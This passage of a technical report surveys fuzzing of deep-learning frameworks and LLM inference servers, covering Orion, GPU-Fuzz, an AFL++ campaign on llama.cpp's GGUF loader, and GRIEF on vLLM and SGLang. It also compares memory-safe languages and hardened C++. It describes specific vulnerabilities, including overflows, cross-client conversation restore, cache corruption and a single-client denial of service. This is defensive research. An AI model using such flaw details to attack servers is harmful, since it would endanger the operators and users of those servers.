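| IvySyn | Yes | No | 80 | 25 |

Type information helped Atheris considerably, but coverage feedback rarely led it to a crash that IvySyn's pool could not produce. One likely reason is that a multiplication executes the same instructions whether or not it overflows. If the fuzzer raises a dimension from 10 to 1,000,000, the new input may reach no new branch and be discarded, even though it is much closer to causing an overflow. IvySyn avoids this problem by trying extreme values immediately.

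The comparison somewhat favours IvySyn, because its pool came from past bugs in the same two frameworks. The results also don't show that IvySyn would beat FlashFuzz, which has better harnesses than the ones Atheris used here. Qin and colleagues did not test IvySyn against FlashFuzz.

IvySyn skips TensorFlow kernels that share data between calls, so it would miss a flaw that depends on timing, like llama-server's use after free.

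### Orion: rules from past vulnerabilities

Unlike FlashFuzz, which tries to keep arguments consistent with each other, the fuzzer Orion deliberately makes some of them inconsistent. In *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues (2023) studied 376 past vulnerabilities, 278 in TensorFlow and 98 in PyTorch, and turned their causes into Orion's 14 rules for changing a function's arguments. One rule adds a dimension to one of two tensors whose shapes should match and removes a dimension from the other. Other rules insert very large integers, negative numbers or empty values.

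Orion ran each function 1,000 times. The researchers reported 135 problems in TensorFlow 2.13.0 and PyTorch 1.13.1. Developers had confirmed 76 of these and fixed seven, all in PyTorch. The most productive rule, which inserts a very large integer, exposed 25 of the confirmed problems.

Mismatched tensor shapes led to only five of Orion's findings. *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries*, a later version of the paper by Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues, attributes 85 of the past vulnerabilities to such mismatches. Developers may have added many of the missing shape checks by the time Orion ran. In the later version, the researchers also explain that they derived the rules from older releases and tested them on newer ones, so Orion could not succeed just by finding the bugs behind its rules again.

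Shiri Harzevili and colleagues use the word "vulnerability" loosely. PyTorch had only four CVEs at the time, so they searched its bug reports for terms such as "wrong result" and "slow" as well as "buffer overflow". Orion also counts an unexpected runtime error as a crash. Its 76 confirmed problems include segmentation faults, but the total doesn't separate those from bugs that an attacker could not use.

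### GPU-Fuzz: solve for unusual but valid parameters

*GPU-Fuzz* tests GPU kernels, which AddressSanitizer doesn't cover, and runs every test under compute-sanitizer. It chooses the parameters with a constraint solver, a program that finds values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities.

For a convolution, the main equation gives the height of the output:

H_out = ⌊(H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S⌋ + 1

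Here H_in is the height of the input, P the padding added at each edge, K the height of the filter, D the spacing between the filter's elements and S the stride. With H_in = 128, P = 1, K = 5, D = 1 and S = 1, the output height is 126. These parameters are valid together, so the framework should accept them and run the kernel.

Without extra conditions, a solver tends to return similar solutions. So after each test, GPU-Fuzz picks a parameter at random and forbids its current value. It also applies a hash function, which turns similar numbers into very different ones, and forbids values with the same hash. These conditions push the solver towards parameter combinations that a human tester would be unlikely to try.

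One such combination revealed a flaw in PyTorch's two-dimensional transposed convolution, an operator that enlarges its input. A stride of 200 in both directions made the output thousands of times larger than the input. PyTorch calculated the number of elements in 64 bits but converted it to 32 bits, which were too few to hold it, before working out how many GPU threads to start. Compute-sanitizer reported a write outside the allocated memory, but Python showed no error.

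Seven of the 13 bugs GPU-Fuzz found were invalid memory accesses. The paper's conclusion describes most of the 13 as silent memory errors, but the paper lists only five, plus a TensorFlow read that was silent at first and could cause a crash later. The developers had confirmed 11 bugs and fixed one when the paper appeared in February 2026. The seven PyTorch bugs were in version 2.3.1, which was more than a year old by then.

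In a comparison on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz found an average of 26 memory errors per four-hour run, while NNSmith, which generates whole neural networks, found none. The whole study reports only seven distinct errors, so the 26 probably include several failing inputs for the same bug. NNSmith did find 293 cases of inconsistent results, which GPU-Fuzz doesn't look for.

The main obstacle to wider use is that people must extract the operators' constraints from the documentation by hand. Two researchers spent about a month extracting 45 constraints for 13 operators, and the frameworks have hundreds.

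### How many crashes are memory corruption?

Christou and colleagues give the most useful breakdown of causes, because they used AddressSanitizer to diagnose most of the segmentation faults that IvySyn reproduced.

| Cause of the crash | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow stopped itself after a failed internal check | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Arithmetic exception | 4 | 16 | 20 |
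| Access through a null pointer | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Invalid read | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Invalid write | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| GPU crash that AddressSanitizer could not analyse | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Using a null pointer usually just crashes the program, because the pointer holds the address 0, which normally belongs to no valid block. The invalid reads and writes, which could disclose or corrupt data, make up 27 of the 135 crashes (20%). A CVE does not necessarily indicate an invalid read or write, because 22 of IvySyn's 39 CVEs were for failed internal checks, which stop the process but leave memory intact.

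Of the 55 IvySyn segmentation faults that the researchers could analyse, 27 were real memory corruption. If the same share held for FlashFuzz's eight segmentation faults, about four would be real memory corruption, but Qin and colleagues don't say what caused them.

Two other fuzzers add little evidence about memory safety. *The Seeds of the FUTURE Sprout from History* (Li, Wu and Ling) reports 148 bugs in 452 functions, but only ten received CVEs. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares equivalent functions in seven frameworks and reports 68 wrong or inconsistent results and four crashes, none of which it identifies as a memory error.

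### How many could an attacker reach?

None of these studies measured how many of the bugs it found could be reached by an attacker through a deployed model. The fuzzers call functions directly and can choose every argument. In a deployed model, the model file normally fixes the operators and settings such as stride and padding, so a client can usually choose only the values in the input tensor and sometimes its dimensions.

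The transposed-convolution flaw depended on a stride of 200, which few real models would use. Someone who supplied a malicious model could set that stride, but a client who only sent an image could not. But clients may be able to exploit an operator that uses its input as indices. IvySyn found such a flaw in TensorFlow's edit-distance operator, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The operator's kernel accepted an index far below 0 and wrote to an invalid address. A client could trigger this only if the model contained the operator and passed the client's numbers to it as indices.

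Christou and colleagues assume that the victim is an application, such as IBM's Watson Discovery, that passes outside data to TensorFlow. IBM has issued notices about TensorFlow flaws that an attacker could exploit with a crafted request. The researchers did not trace any of their own crashes through such an application, so they did not demonstrate an attack on one using any of the 61 fixed vulnerabilities.

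Administrators can narrow down the list for their own servers. The scripts for reduced builds list a model's operators, which shows whether the model uses an affected one. If it does, the administrator can check which of that operator's arguments come from the client. This rules out little on a server that accepts models from its users, because the users choose both the operators and their settings.

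### How many were fixed?

The published numbers of fixes are low, but they date from when each paper appeared, often soon after the researchers had reported the bugs. TensorFlow's developers had fixed none of Orion's 49 confirmed problems and one of FlashFuzz's 22 bugs. PyTorch's developers had fixed seven of Orion's 27 and seven of FlashFuzz's 20. In the August 2026 study by Duan and colleagues, TensorFlow's developers had fixed three of five reported problems and PyTorch's had fixed five of seven, so both projects still act on such reports.

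Shiri Harzevili and colleagues also ran fuzzers on old releases and checked which of the problems they found remained in newer ones. Of Orion's 236 detections in ordinary user functions of TensorFlow 2.3.0 and 2.4.0, 215 were gone by version 2.13.0, about three years later. In PyTorch, 27 of 72 were gone by version 1.13.1. DeepRel, another fuzzer in the same test, showed the opposite pattern, with 31 of 179 detections gone in TensorFlow and 91 of 95 in PyTorch. The fix rate therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of bug a fuzzer finds, and neither project has a clearly better record.

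Fuzzers also tend to miss each other's findings. On kernels that both could test, IvySyn found 19 crashes that the older tool DocTer missed, and DocTer found 11 that IvySyn missed. DocTer could vary some settings that IvySyn did not, and it filled tensors with different random numbers, while IvySyn repeated a single value. Even after developers fix every crash found by one fuzzer, another will probably find more.

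### Continuous fuzzing

The studies describe campaigns that lasted hours or days. In continuous fuzzing, a project runs its harnesses on each new version of the code and keeps the queue of useful inputs between runs. This can catch flaws that a later change introduces, such as the one that made vLLM's index check unreliable.

TensorFlow has the clearest record of operator fuzzing. Christou (2023), in *IvySyn*, a blog post about the tool of that name, reports that Google was already testing TensorFlow continuously when the tool found bugs in it. Continuous testing had therefore missed many flaws, probably because a coverage-guided fuzzer reaches only functions that have a suitable harness. This evidence is more than three years old and doesn't establish how much of TensorFlow Google fuzzes today.

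For PyTorch, the same post says only that several parties test it extensively. FlashFuzz, IvySyn, Orion, GPU-Fuzz and the tool from Duan and colleagues did not test ONNX Runtime, so their results are not evidence about its kernels. ONNX Runtime's developers added tests with invalid indices when they fixed the flaws described earlier. Such tests keep a known flaw from returning, but they try only a few chosen values and cannot replace fuzzing.

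The coverage figures in these studies come from research campaigns, not from any project's continuous fuzzing. Duan and colleagues executed 25.18% of PyTorch's lines and 26.74% of TensorFlow's with a total time limit of 12 hours. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) reports that its tool, VistaFuzz, reached more functions and had higher coverage than comparable fuzzers on both frameworks.

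Even complete line coverage would not rule out memory errors. The conversion to 32 bits in PyTorch's transposed convolution runs for small tensors too, so an ordinary test covers that line without revealing the flaw. A project that fuzzes continuously should therefore add extreme but valid sizes to its seeds and run GPU kernels under a GPU sanitizer.

Running all 1,813 of FlashFuzz's harnesses for eight hours each takes about 14,500 hours of computing time, a manageable six days on 100 machines that each run one harness at a time. People must also examine each potential bug. Qin and colleagues spent 10 to 30 minutes on each, checking whether it was new and whether the crash also occurred from Python. Testing from Python is particularly important for TensorFlow because some of its argument checks exist only in the Python layer, so a harness that calls the C++ code directly can report crashes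 that no Python program could cause.

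## What does fuzzing of model files and live servers find, and what does a clean run show?

A fuzzer can mutate a model file directly because the file is a string of bytes, but fuzzing an operator requires a harness that builds consistent tensors. Fuzzing a live server requires sending concurrent requests, because some flaws appear only when several valid requests overlap.

### A day of fuzzing on the GGUF loader

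*The Illusion of Local Privacy*, a study of whether local servers keep prompts confidential, reports a 2026 test of llama.cpp's GGUF loading code. The researchers first used their test framework, LLAnalyzer, to check whether a malformed model file could corrupt memory before any prompt arrived.

They first tested 80 deliberately damaged files that targeted the C++ reader's validation code, and another 21 that had faulty tensor dimensions, tensor names or metadata lengths in the header. They then ran AFL++, a coverage-guided fuzzer, for 24 hours, starting from valid GGUF files. Besides AddressSanitizer, they used UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which checks for operations whose result C++ leaves undefined, such as division by zero. AFL++ ran the parser more than 12 million times, or about 139 times a second.

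The loader rejected every deliberately damaged file. Fuzzing produced no crashes or sanitizer reports, and no malformed file got past the parser into model initialization. The researchers say this result applies only to the files, software configuration, mutations and campaign they used, and that undiscovered flaws may exist outside the states they explored.

The result covers less code than the phrase "model loading" suggests. After parsing a file, llama.cpp sets up the vocabulary, creates the tensors and loads the weights. If the parser stopped every malformed file, none reached that later code. The paper gives no figure for code coverage, so readers can't tell how much of the parser ran. It also doesn't explain how the researchers decided which of AFL++'s files were malformed, even though some mutations, such as changing only a weight, produce valid files.

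### What 12 million clean executions rule out

Suppose every execution fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n executions all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

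With n = 12,000,000, the limit is 2.5 × 10^−7, or one failure in four million executions. The Wilson interval, which the researchers use for their other experiments, gives a similar upper limit of 3.2 × 10^−7.

Fuzzing with AFL++ violates this bound's assumption that inputs are drawn independently, because AFL++ builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. The bound also assumes that the sanitizers detect every failure.

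The bigger problem is that p describes the files AFL++ generates, and an attacker chooses files differently. Suppose a flaw occurs only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, and the fuzzer fills that field at random. Each execution has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the flaw, roughly a thousandth of the limit above. Twelve million executions would miss it 99.7% of the time, but an attacker who has read the code could trigger it with a single file containing that value.

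Real fuzzers do better than this on a single field because they deliberately try extreme values. An overflow in a size calculation can be harder to trigger. The one in llama.cpp's tensor-size function required a particular combination of several dimensions.

### Why others still found flaws in llama.cpp

Other researchers reported many memory-safety flaws in llama.cpp in the same year. These six show how that can be consistent with a clean run:

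| CVE | Location of the flaw | Likely reason the campaign did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026-33298 | Tensor-size calculation | Fixed before the test |
| 2026-27940 | Memory calculation in the GGUF loader | Fixed before the test |
| 2026-52131 | Assertion in the GGUF reader | Affects only older builds |
| 2026-2069 | Grammar code | Outside the GGUF loader |
| 2026-21869 | Request field in llama-server | Outside the GGUF loader |
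| 2026-43632 | Tokenization while the server unloads a model | Depends on timing |

The first two are the overflows described earlier. Build b8146 contains the fixes for both, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*. Both flaws were public by March 2026. The LLAnalyzer study includes an internet survey from July, so the llama.cpp version it tested probably contained both fixes.

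OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) appeared in September but covers only builds up to b5693, which dates from around June 2025. The year in a CVE number therefore doesn't show how old the faulty code is.

The other three flaws don't involve parsing a GGUF file. Debian records a stack overflow in the code that makes a model's output follow a grammar. Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026) covers the negative `n_discard` value sent in a request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) describes one of the idle-server flaws that Tokarev and Itach found by reading the code and considering how two threads could interact.

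### When a harness hardly tests its target

Some fuzzing harnesses run very little of the code they target. llama.cpp has several harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Fuzz Introspector (2026), a coverage report from 12 April, compares the number of call sites (places where one function calls another) that each harness could reach with the number it ran.

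| Harness | Call sites within reach | Never executed |
|---|---|---|
| `fuzz_apply_template` | 95 | 2.1% |
| `fuzz_json_to_grammar` | 851 | 43.2% |
| `fuzz_grammar` | 562 | 82.7% |
| `fuzz_inference` | 8,990 | 94.0% |
| `fuzz_load_model` | 7,681 | 98.6% |
| `fuzz_structured` | 7,686 | 98.6% |

The first harness tests a small piece of text processing almost completely. The bottom two load models, and each covered only 5.53% of the functions it could reach. In both, a single obstacle blocked 7,449 call sites. Fuzzing for longer might not help, because a developer may have to change the harness or its seeds to get past such an obstacle.

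An earlier Fuzz Introspector report (2025) shows a llama.cpp harness that never executed 98.9% of its call sites. The largest obstacle was in the model-loading function and kept the harness from reaching `gguf_init_from_file`, which reads GGUF files. Such a harness could run for months without a crash and provide no evidence about the parser.

These percentages somewhat exaggerate the gap because the tool only estimates which code is reachable, and no single model uses the code for every architecture that llama.cpp supports. The gap still explains how a flaw can survive in a component that has a harness, as the grammar overflow may have done.

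The flaws a harness can find also depend on how much of the loading process it runs. *Specialized Harnesses*, part of the documentation for the independent fuzzing tool Crucible, lists separate harnesses for parsing a GGUF file, for parsing it and allocating its tensors, and for loading the complete model. In CVE-2026-27940, the invalid write happens only when the loader reads the tensor data into the undersized block, so a harness that only parses the file would report nothing, even on a vulnerable build. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer's standard checks would not report the integer overflow either, because C++ defines what happens when an unsigned integer wraps around.

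Crucible also has a mutator that works on the structure of the file. If an ordinary fuzzer changes a string's declared length at random, the parser misreads everything after it and soon rejects the file. A structure-aware mutator can change one field and keep the rest consistent, so the parser reads further into the file.

The size of the seed files also limits what fuzzing can find. LLAnalyzer's seeds were probably very small, because AFL++ can't have been copying multi-gigabyte models at 139 executions a second. A fuzzer that works with small files will never produce the vocabulary entry of more than two billion bytes needed to trigger the 2025 flaw in llama.cpp's conversion of tokens to text.

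### Reading the code can also overstate a problem

*Security Advisory* (2026), posted to the public oss-security mailing list in May, reports one person's audit of llama.cpp's GGUF readers. It lists six problems and rates one as critical, but the auditor posted it the day they found the problems, and it includes no response from llama.cpp's maintainers.

The item rated critical is a missing upper limit on a file's alignment value. The loader rounds positions in the file to multiples of this value, and a very large value can make the rounding overflow, but only on 32-bit systems. Another item is that the Python reader lacks the C++ reader's limit of four dimensions per tensor. A header that declares 4,294,967,295 dimensions of eight bytes each would make a conversion tool try to read about 32 GB. LLAnalyzer fuzzed the C++ reader on a 64-bit machine, so it could not have found either problem.

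Another item warns that the C++ reader might divide by zero if a tensor type has a block size of zero. A division by zero would normally stop the process, so in this case 12 million executions without one give some reason to doubt that a file can cause it. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the campaign covered that line, and nobody has published that coverage.

The LLAnalyzer paper gives a good general rule for interpreting negative results, which is to run a positive control first. For fuzzing, this means testing a version with a known flaw, such as a llama.cpp build from just before b8146, which contains the overflow in the memory calculation. If the same harness, seeds and running time don't reveal that overflow, a clean run on a newer build is weak evidence that similar flaws are absent. The paper describes no such control for the GGUF campaign.

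### Fuzzing with overlapping requests

The same researchers found a serious flaw in llama-server by using two clients instead of a fuzzer. When an administrator had enabled saved conversations, any client with a valid key could restore a conversation that another client had saved. This worked in all 200 trials. Every request was valid, the server kept running, and a memory sanitizer would have reported nothing.

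A fuzzer that recognises only crashes would miss such failures, which are common in inference engines. Liu and colleagues found that about a third of bugs in these engines had symptoms other than a crash. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present GRIEF, a fuzzer that looks for these failures. They assume the attacker is an ordinary client who sends only valid requests.

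GRIEF's input is a trace, which is a list of timed events. An event can send a request, cancel it, disconnect the client or wait. Each request has two labels. One identifies the request, so that a later event can cancel it. The other identifies its prompt family, a group of requests that all contain the same text. GRIEF can therefore change the timing or the neighbouring requests while keeping the prompt fixed. If the answer then changes, the cause is probably in the server.

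GRIEF mutates traces in several ways:

- It shifts the times of events, which changes which requests the server processes together.
- It inserts, deletes or changes events, for example by adding a cancellation while a request is still running.
- It joins parts of different traces, after adjusting the times and labels so that the result is still valid.
- It combines traces deliberately, so that one fills the key-value cache just before another puts the server under heavy load.

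GRIEF decides which traces to keep based on signals such as response times, request outcomes, memory use and key-value cache events, rather than on newly executed branches.

### Recognising a wrong answer

After each trace, GRIEF checks for timeouts, stalls, unusually slow first tokens, corrupted output and cache memory that the server failed to release. Anything suspicious goes to a second stage, because a busy server can be slow or vary its answers without having a bug. Two runs can differ even when the server is set to always pick the most likely token, because it may add numbers in a different order when other requests share the batch, and rounding can then change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

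GRIEF therefore replays the suspicious requests under controlled conditions and records the probabilities of the tokens. If the answers are identical, it drops the case. Otherwise, it finds the first position where they differ. Let y be the original token there and y′ the token from the replay. GRIEF calculates

Δ = log P(y′) − log P(y),

with both probabilities taken from the replay. It dismisses the difference if y is among the most likely tokens and Δ is below a set tolerance.

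Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, and the replay gives y′ a probability of 0.42 and y a probability of 0.40. Then Δ = ln(0.42 / 0.40) ≈ 0.05, and GRIEF treats the change as rounding. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.0001, Δ is about 9.2. A clean run would almost never have produced y, the original token, so GRIEF reports a failure. This rule avoids many false alarms, but it also misses real corruption that only swaps two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

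If the engine provides enough information, GRIEF can also track blocks of the key-value cache. It can then detect, for example, that the server reused a block computed with one adapter for a request that uses another. This can reveal a fault before any answer has changed. GRIEF reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two thirds of repeated runs.

### What the campaigns on vLLM and SGLang found

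Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine, with a language model of only half a billion parameters so that requests finished quickly. They tested vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10.post1. The paper sorts the findings by effect:

| Effect | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
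| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The paper's abstract, from May 2026, lists 15 vulnerabilities and two CVEs. Brachfeld (2026), a University of Maryland notice from 15 July, lists 16 vulnerabilities and four CVEs. All three versions list ten confirmed findings, so the vulnerability totals differ only in the number of findings that developers had not confirmed.

None of these classes is memory corruption in the sense of an out-of-bounds access or a use after free. "Corrupted state" here means the server uses stale or wrong contents from the key-value cache. The memory is allocated and the access can be valid, but the data belongs to another request.

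To measure the effect of one such flaw, CVE-2026-7141, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model school mathematics problems ten times under each of three conditions: alone, beside a normal request, and beside a request that triggered the flaw. On one problem, the model consistently answered 87 when the request ran alone and 63 when it ran beside the trigger. Its explanation beside the trigger was still fluent but left out one of the numbers it had to add, so a user would probably blame the model for the mistake.

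The attacker had little control over the result. For each affected request, three unrelated trigger prompts produced identical corrupted answers, so the wrong answer did not come from the trigger's text. Brachfeld reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. The May paper's controlled experiment does not show this, though the notice may refer to a different finding.

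In the slowdown experiment, eight clients used a vLLM server while a ninth repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, never more than one at a time. Before the ninth client started, the other eight completed 3,618 requests, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Performance recovered when the ninth client stopped.

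The server reported no error during this time. The requests increased the CPU work in vLLM's main loop, and the operating system repeatedly paused that loop while the GPU waited. The result is denial of service for everyone who shares the server. Fairer scheduling inside vLLM would not fix this, because the paused loop makes the scheduling decisions.

The crash occurred in SGLang when requests with different adapters arrived together while the cache was nearly full. The scheduler's list of active adapters no longer matched the adapters in memory, and a failed assertion stopped the process. GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes and fewer than 200 traces. The server kept answering normally for a while before it crashed, so its logs did not show the cause. The saved trace of 53 events reproduced the crash in about ten seconds.

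A clean run of GRIEF would be hard to interpret, because a trace with slightly different timing might still fail. The published tests also don't cover distributed serving, structured output or speculative decoding, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work. Speculative decoding needs this kind of test, because the invalid recovered token in vLLM also required a particular mix of overlapping requests.

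### What AI-assisted review has found

In 2026, AI helped people find flaws in several runtimes or bypass their protections. According to CERT/CC, the researcher who reported CVE-2026-5757 in Ollama's quantizer used AI, and a reviewer used Claude to produce the first bypass of SGLang's SafeUnpickler. Such cases are hard to count because CVE descriptions usually cover the flaw and its fix, not how someone found it.

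The clearest large result comes from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library written in C that its developers had been fuzzing for years. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* reports that the company's AI system discovered all twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities announced in OpenSSL's security release of 27 January 2026. This is good evidence that AI can find flaws that fuzzing misses in mature C code. Inference engines are younger and change faster, so similar tools would probably find many flaws in them, but the OpenSSL result doesn't measure that.

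*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes maintainers dealing with a seemingly endless flood of vulnerability reports from researchers who use language models to search open-source code. The maintainers also use such models to write fixes and advisories.

llama.cpp's volunteers tightened their rules within a few hundred builds. In build b7593, llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* permitted people to find flaws and write reports with AI if they disclosed this and checked the result thoroughly. By build b8064, llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* allowed AI only as an assistant, refused reports written entirely by AI, and required a working demonstration as a script or file.

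A fuzzer meets the last requirement automatically because it saves the input that caused the failure. Someone who finds a flaw by reading code, with or without AI, still has to build an input that triggers it. For flaws that depend on timing, a trace like GRIEF's could serve as the demonstration. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving AI agents these traces together with the replay results, but they leave open how an agent should tell a real bug from ordinary variation in a busy server.

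## How do memory-safe languages, built-in bounds checks and sandboxes compare?

Memory-safe languages and bounds-checked libraries check memory accesses throughout a program, so they can stop a flaw that no developer has noticed. A sandbox limits what the affected process can reach but doesn't prevent the flaw. Google has measured the effect of memory-safe languages and checked libraries across whole products, so its results offer a useful comparison for the measures described so far. According to a Google presentation (2025), the company learned from fuzzing and sanitizers how large its memory-safety problem was, but these tools were not enough to make a real difference to about a billion lines of C++.

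### Languages that rule out most memory errors

In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can use the value through either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it at a time. The compiler prevents use-after-free errors by rejecting any program in which a reference could outlive its value. The program checks array indices as it runs and stops with an error if one is out of range. Go also checks indices, and it automatically frees memory that the program no longer refers to. Both languages let programmers bypass these protections, for instance to follow a raw pointer, a memory address without a length.

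Google introduced Rust into Android mainly for new code and left much of the existing C and C++ in place. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The share was above 70% every year from 2019 to 2021. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common. According to the security vendor ThreatDown, Google counts flaws from Android's security bulletin, including those that outsiders report for a reward, and flaws that its own staff report.

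Android has other protections as well, so the trend alone doesn't show how much Rust contributed. Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its historical data for C and C++. One flaw is a very small sample, but even the top of a 95% confidence interval, about 5.6 flaws or 1.1 per million lines, is roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to examine it, which could explain part of the difference but hardly a factor of several hundred.

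The one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for AVIF images. It occurred in unsafe Rust, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code, and Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attack anyway, because it surrounds large blocks with inaccessible guard pages, and an overflow into one crashes the program. The case is relevant to runtimes because image decoders are among the components most exposed to untrusted data.

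Rust did not slow Android's developers down. Their Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

A project can get some of the benefit of a memory-safe language by replacing only the code that parses untrusted data. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* describes how Google added a Rust parser for DNS messages to modem firmware with tens of megabytes of C and C++ code. Chromium's developers have also replaced their PNG, JSON and web font parsers with Rust versions. The closest equivalents in a machine-learning runtime are the model loader, request parser and media decoders.

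### A C++ library with bounds checks

C++ programs often store lists in `std::vector`, a standard library type. By default, reading `v[i]` doesn't check whether `i` is within the list's bounds. A hardened version of the library adds this check and stops the program if `i` is out of range. Developers can turn it on with a compiler setting, without rewriting code that already uses types like `std::vector`.

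Google enabled the hardened library in Chrome in 2022 and later across its servers, including those for Search, Gmail and YouTube. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes the server rollout. Engineers first enabled the checks in tests, finding hundreds of bugs, and then in pre-production systems. They extended the checks to production over several months, starting with a few services.

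The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over ten years old. The rate of segmentation faults in production fell by 30%, and services slowed by an average of 0.30%. The checks also disrupted a simulated attack by Google's own staff. Google estimates that the checks will prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new bugs a year.

The slowdown is small partly because the compiler removes checks it can prove unnecessary. Engineers also kept unchecked accesses in a few places where speed was critical, and a very small number of components don't use the hardened library at all. Google attributes the drop in segmentation faults to bugs that engineers fixed. But a failed check also stops a program, usually without causing a segmentation fault, so some crashes may now be counted as a different kind.

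The library is no longer specific to Google. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes how Google and Apple worked together on it. According to Sutter, a longtime member of the C++ standards committee, the 2026 version of the language includes a hardened standard library with checks for dozens of common operations.

The hardened library does not prevent use-after-free bugs, and it checks only accesses made through its own types. It would probably have stopped llama-server's invalid writes after a negative `n_discard` value, because that code moves tokens within a `std::vector`. It would not have stopped the overflow in llama.cpp's token-to-text conversion, which copied bytes into a buffer through a raw pointer. Kernels usually access tensor data through raw pointers too. Google is moving its own C++ to a stricter style that requires bounds checks for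 every access, and a runtime would need similar work to protect its tensors.

### Why such figures are hard to get for runtimes

Google could make these measurements because it controls the code, the compiler settings and the machines. llama.cpp and vLLM run in many different builds on other people's machines, and administrators don't usually send crash reports to the developers.

CVE counts can't fill this gap, because they also depend on each project's rules and on how hard people look for flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat-intelligence group counted 5,045 new CVEs across all software in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. A runtime whose developers halved its flaws during those months could still have received more CVEs than before.

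The same research found 212 vulnerabilities disclosed in inference and serving software in 2026. Nearly a quarter came from endpoints without authentication or from flaws that let a client make the server contact other machines, so the total is a poor baseline for memory safety.

Rust runtimes don't allow a before-and-after comparison either. Hugging Face's machine-learning library candle and the inference engine mistral.rs both began in Rust, so neither has an earlier C++ version. A comparison between candle and llama.cpp would also reflect differences in their features, their number of users and how many researchers examine them.

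A company that runs many llama.cpp servers could still do a smaller experiment. It could compile half of them with the hardened library, send both halves similar requests, and compare crashes, failed checks and speed.

### What Rust and Go leave unprotected

The effect of a safer language depends on the flaw. If llama.cpp's GGUF loader were written in safe Rust, a size calculation could still overflow, because Rust's optimized builds let integers wrap around by default. The program would then stop at the first access past the end of the undersized block, so a malicious file could crash it but not corrupt its memory. The code behind the flaw in llama-server's idle unloading would not compile in safe Rust. A developer would have to share ownership of the model between the threads, which would keep the model in memory until the last request finished.

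A memory-safe language would still allow failures like the ShadowMQ flaws and the stale cache contents that Zhao and colleagues found, because neither involved an invalid memory access. It also doesn't limit how much memory a client can make a server allocate.

Safe code also depends on unsafe code beneath it. Ollama's server is written in Go, but its quantizer bypassed Go's bounds checks, and Ollama runs models with C and C++ code from ggml. The safetensors library needed no unsafe code at the time of its audit, but it only reads files and doesn't run models. Even Rust's standard library has had flaws. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several that Microsoft researchers found with an AI scanner, including some that programs written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. In each bug pattern, unsafe code made an unjustified assumption, such as that a user-supplied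 function would behave correctly.

Most of a model's computation runs on the GPU, where Rust's protections have traditionally not applied. *GPU Offload in Rust* (Drehwald and Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) explains that programmers had to choose between a specialized language tied to one GPU manufacturer and unsafe raw pointers. The paper presents an extension of the Rust compiler that works with GPUs from several manufacturers and produces code that performs competitively with hand-optimized C++.

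*Fearless Concurrency on the GPU*, whose measurements of bounds checks appear above, presents cuTile Rust, a system for NVIDIA GPUs. Before a kernel starts, the CPU divides the output tensor into separate pieces and assigns each piece to one of the small programs that run in parallel. Each program can write only to its own pieces, which prevents several programs from writing to the same position. Bounds checks would miss this mistake because the position is valid. In one test with ordinary unchecked writes, a kernel with a single coordinate left out compiled and ran, but 98–99% of the output elements were wrong.

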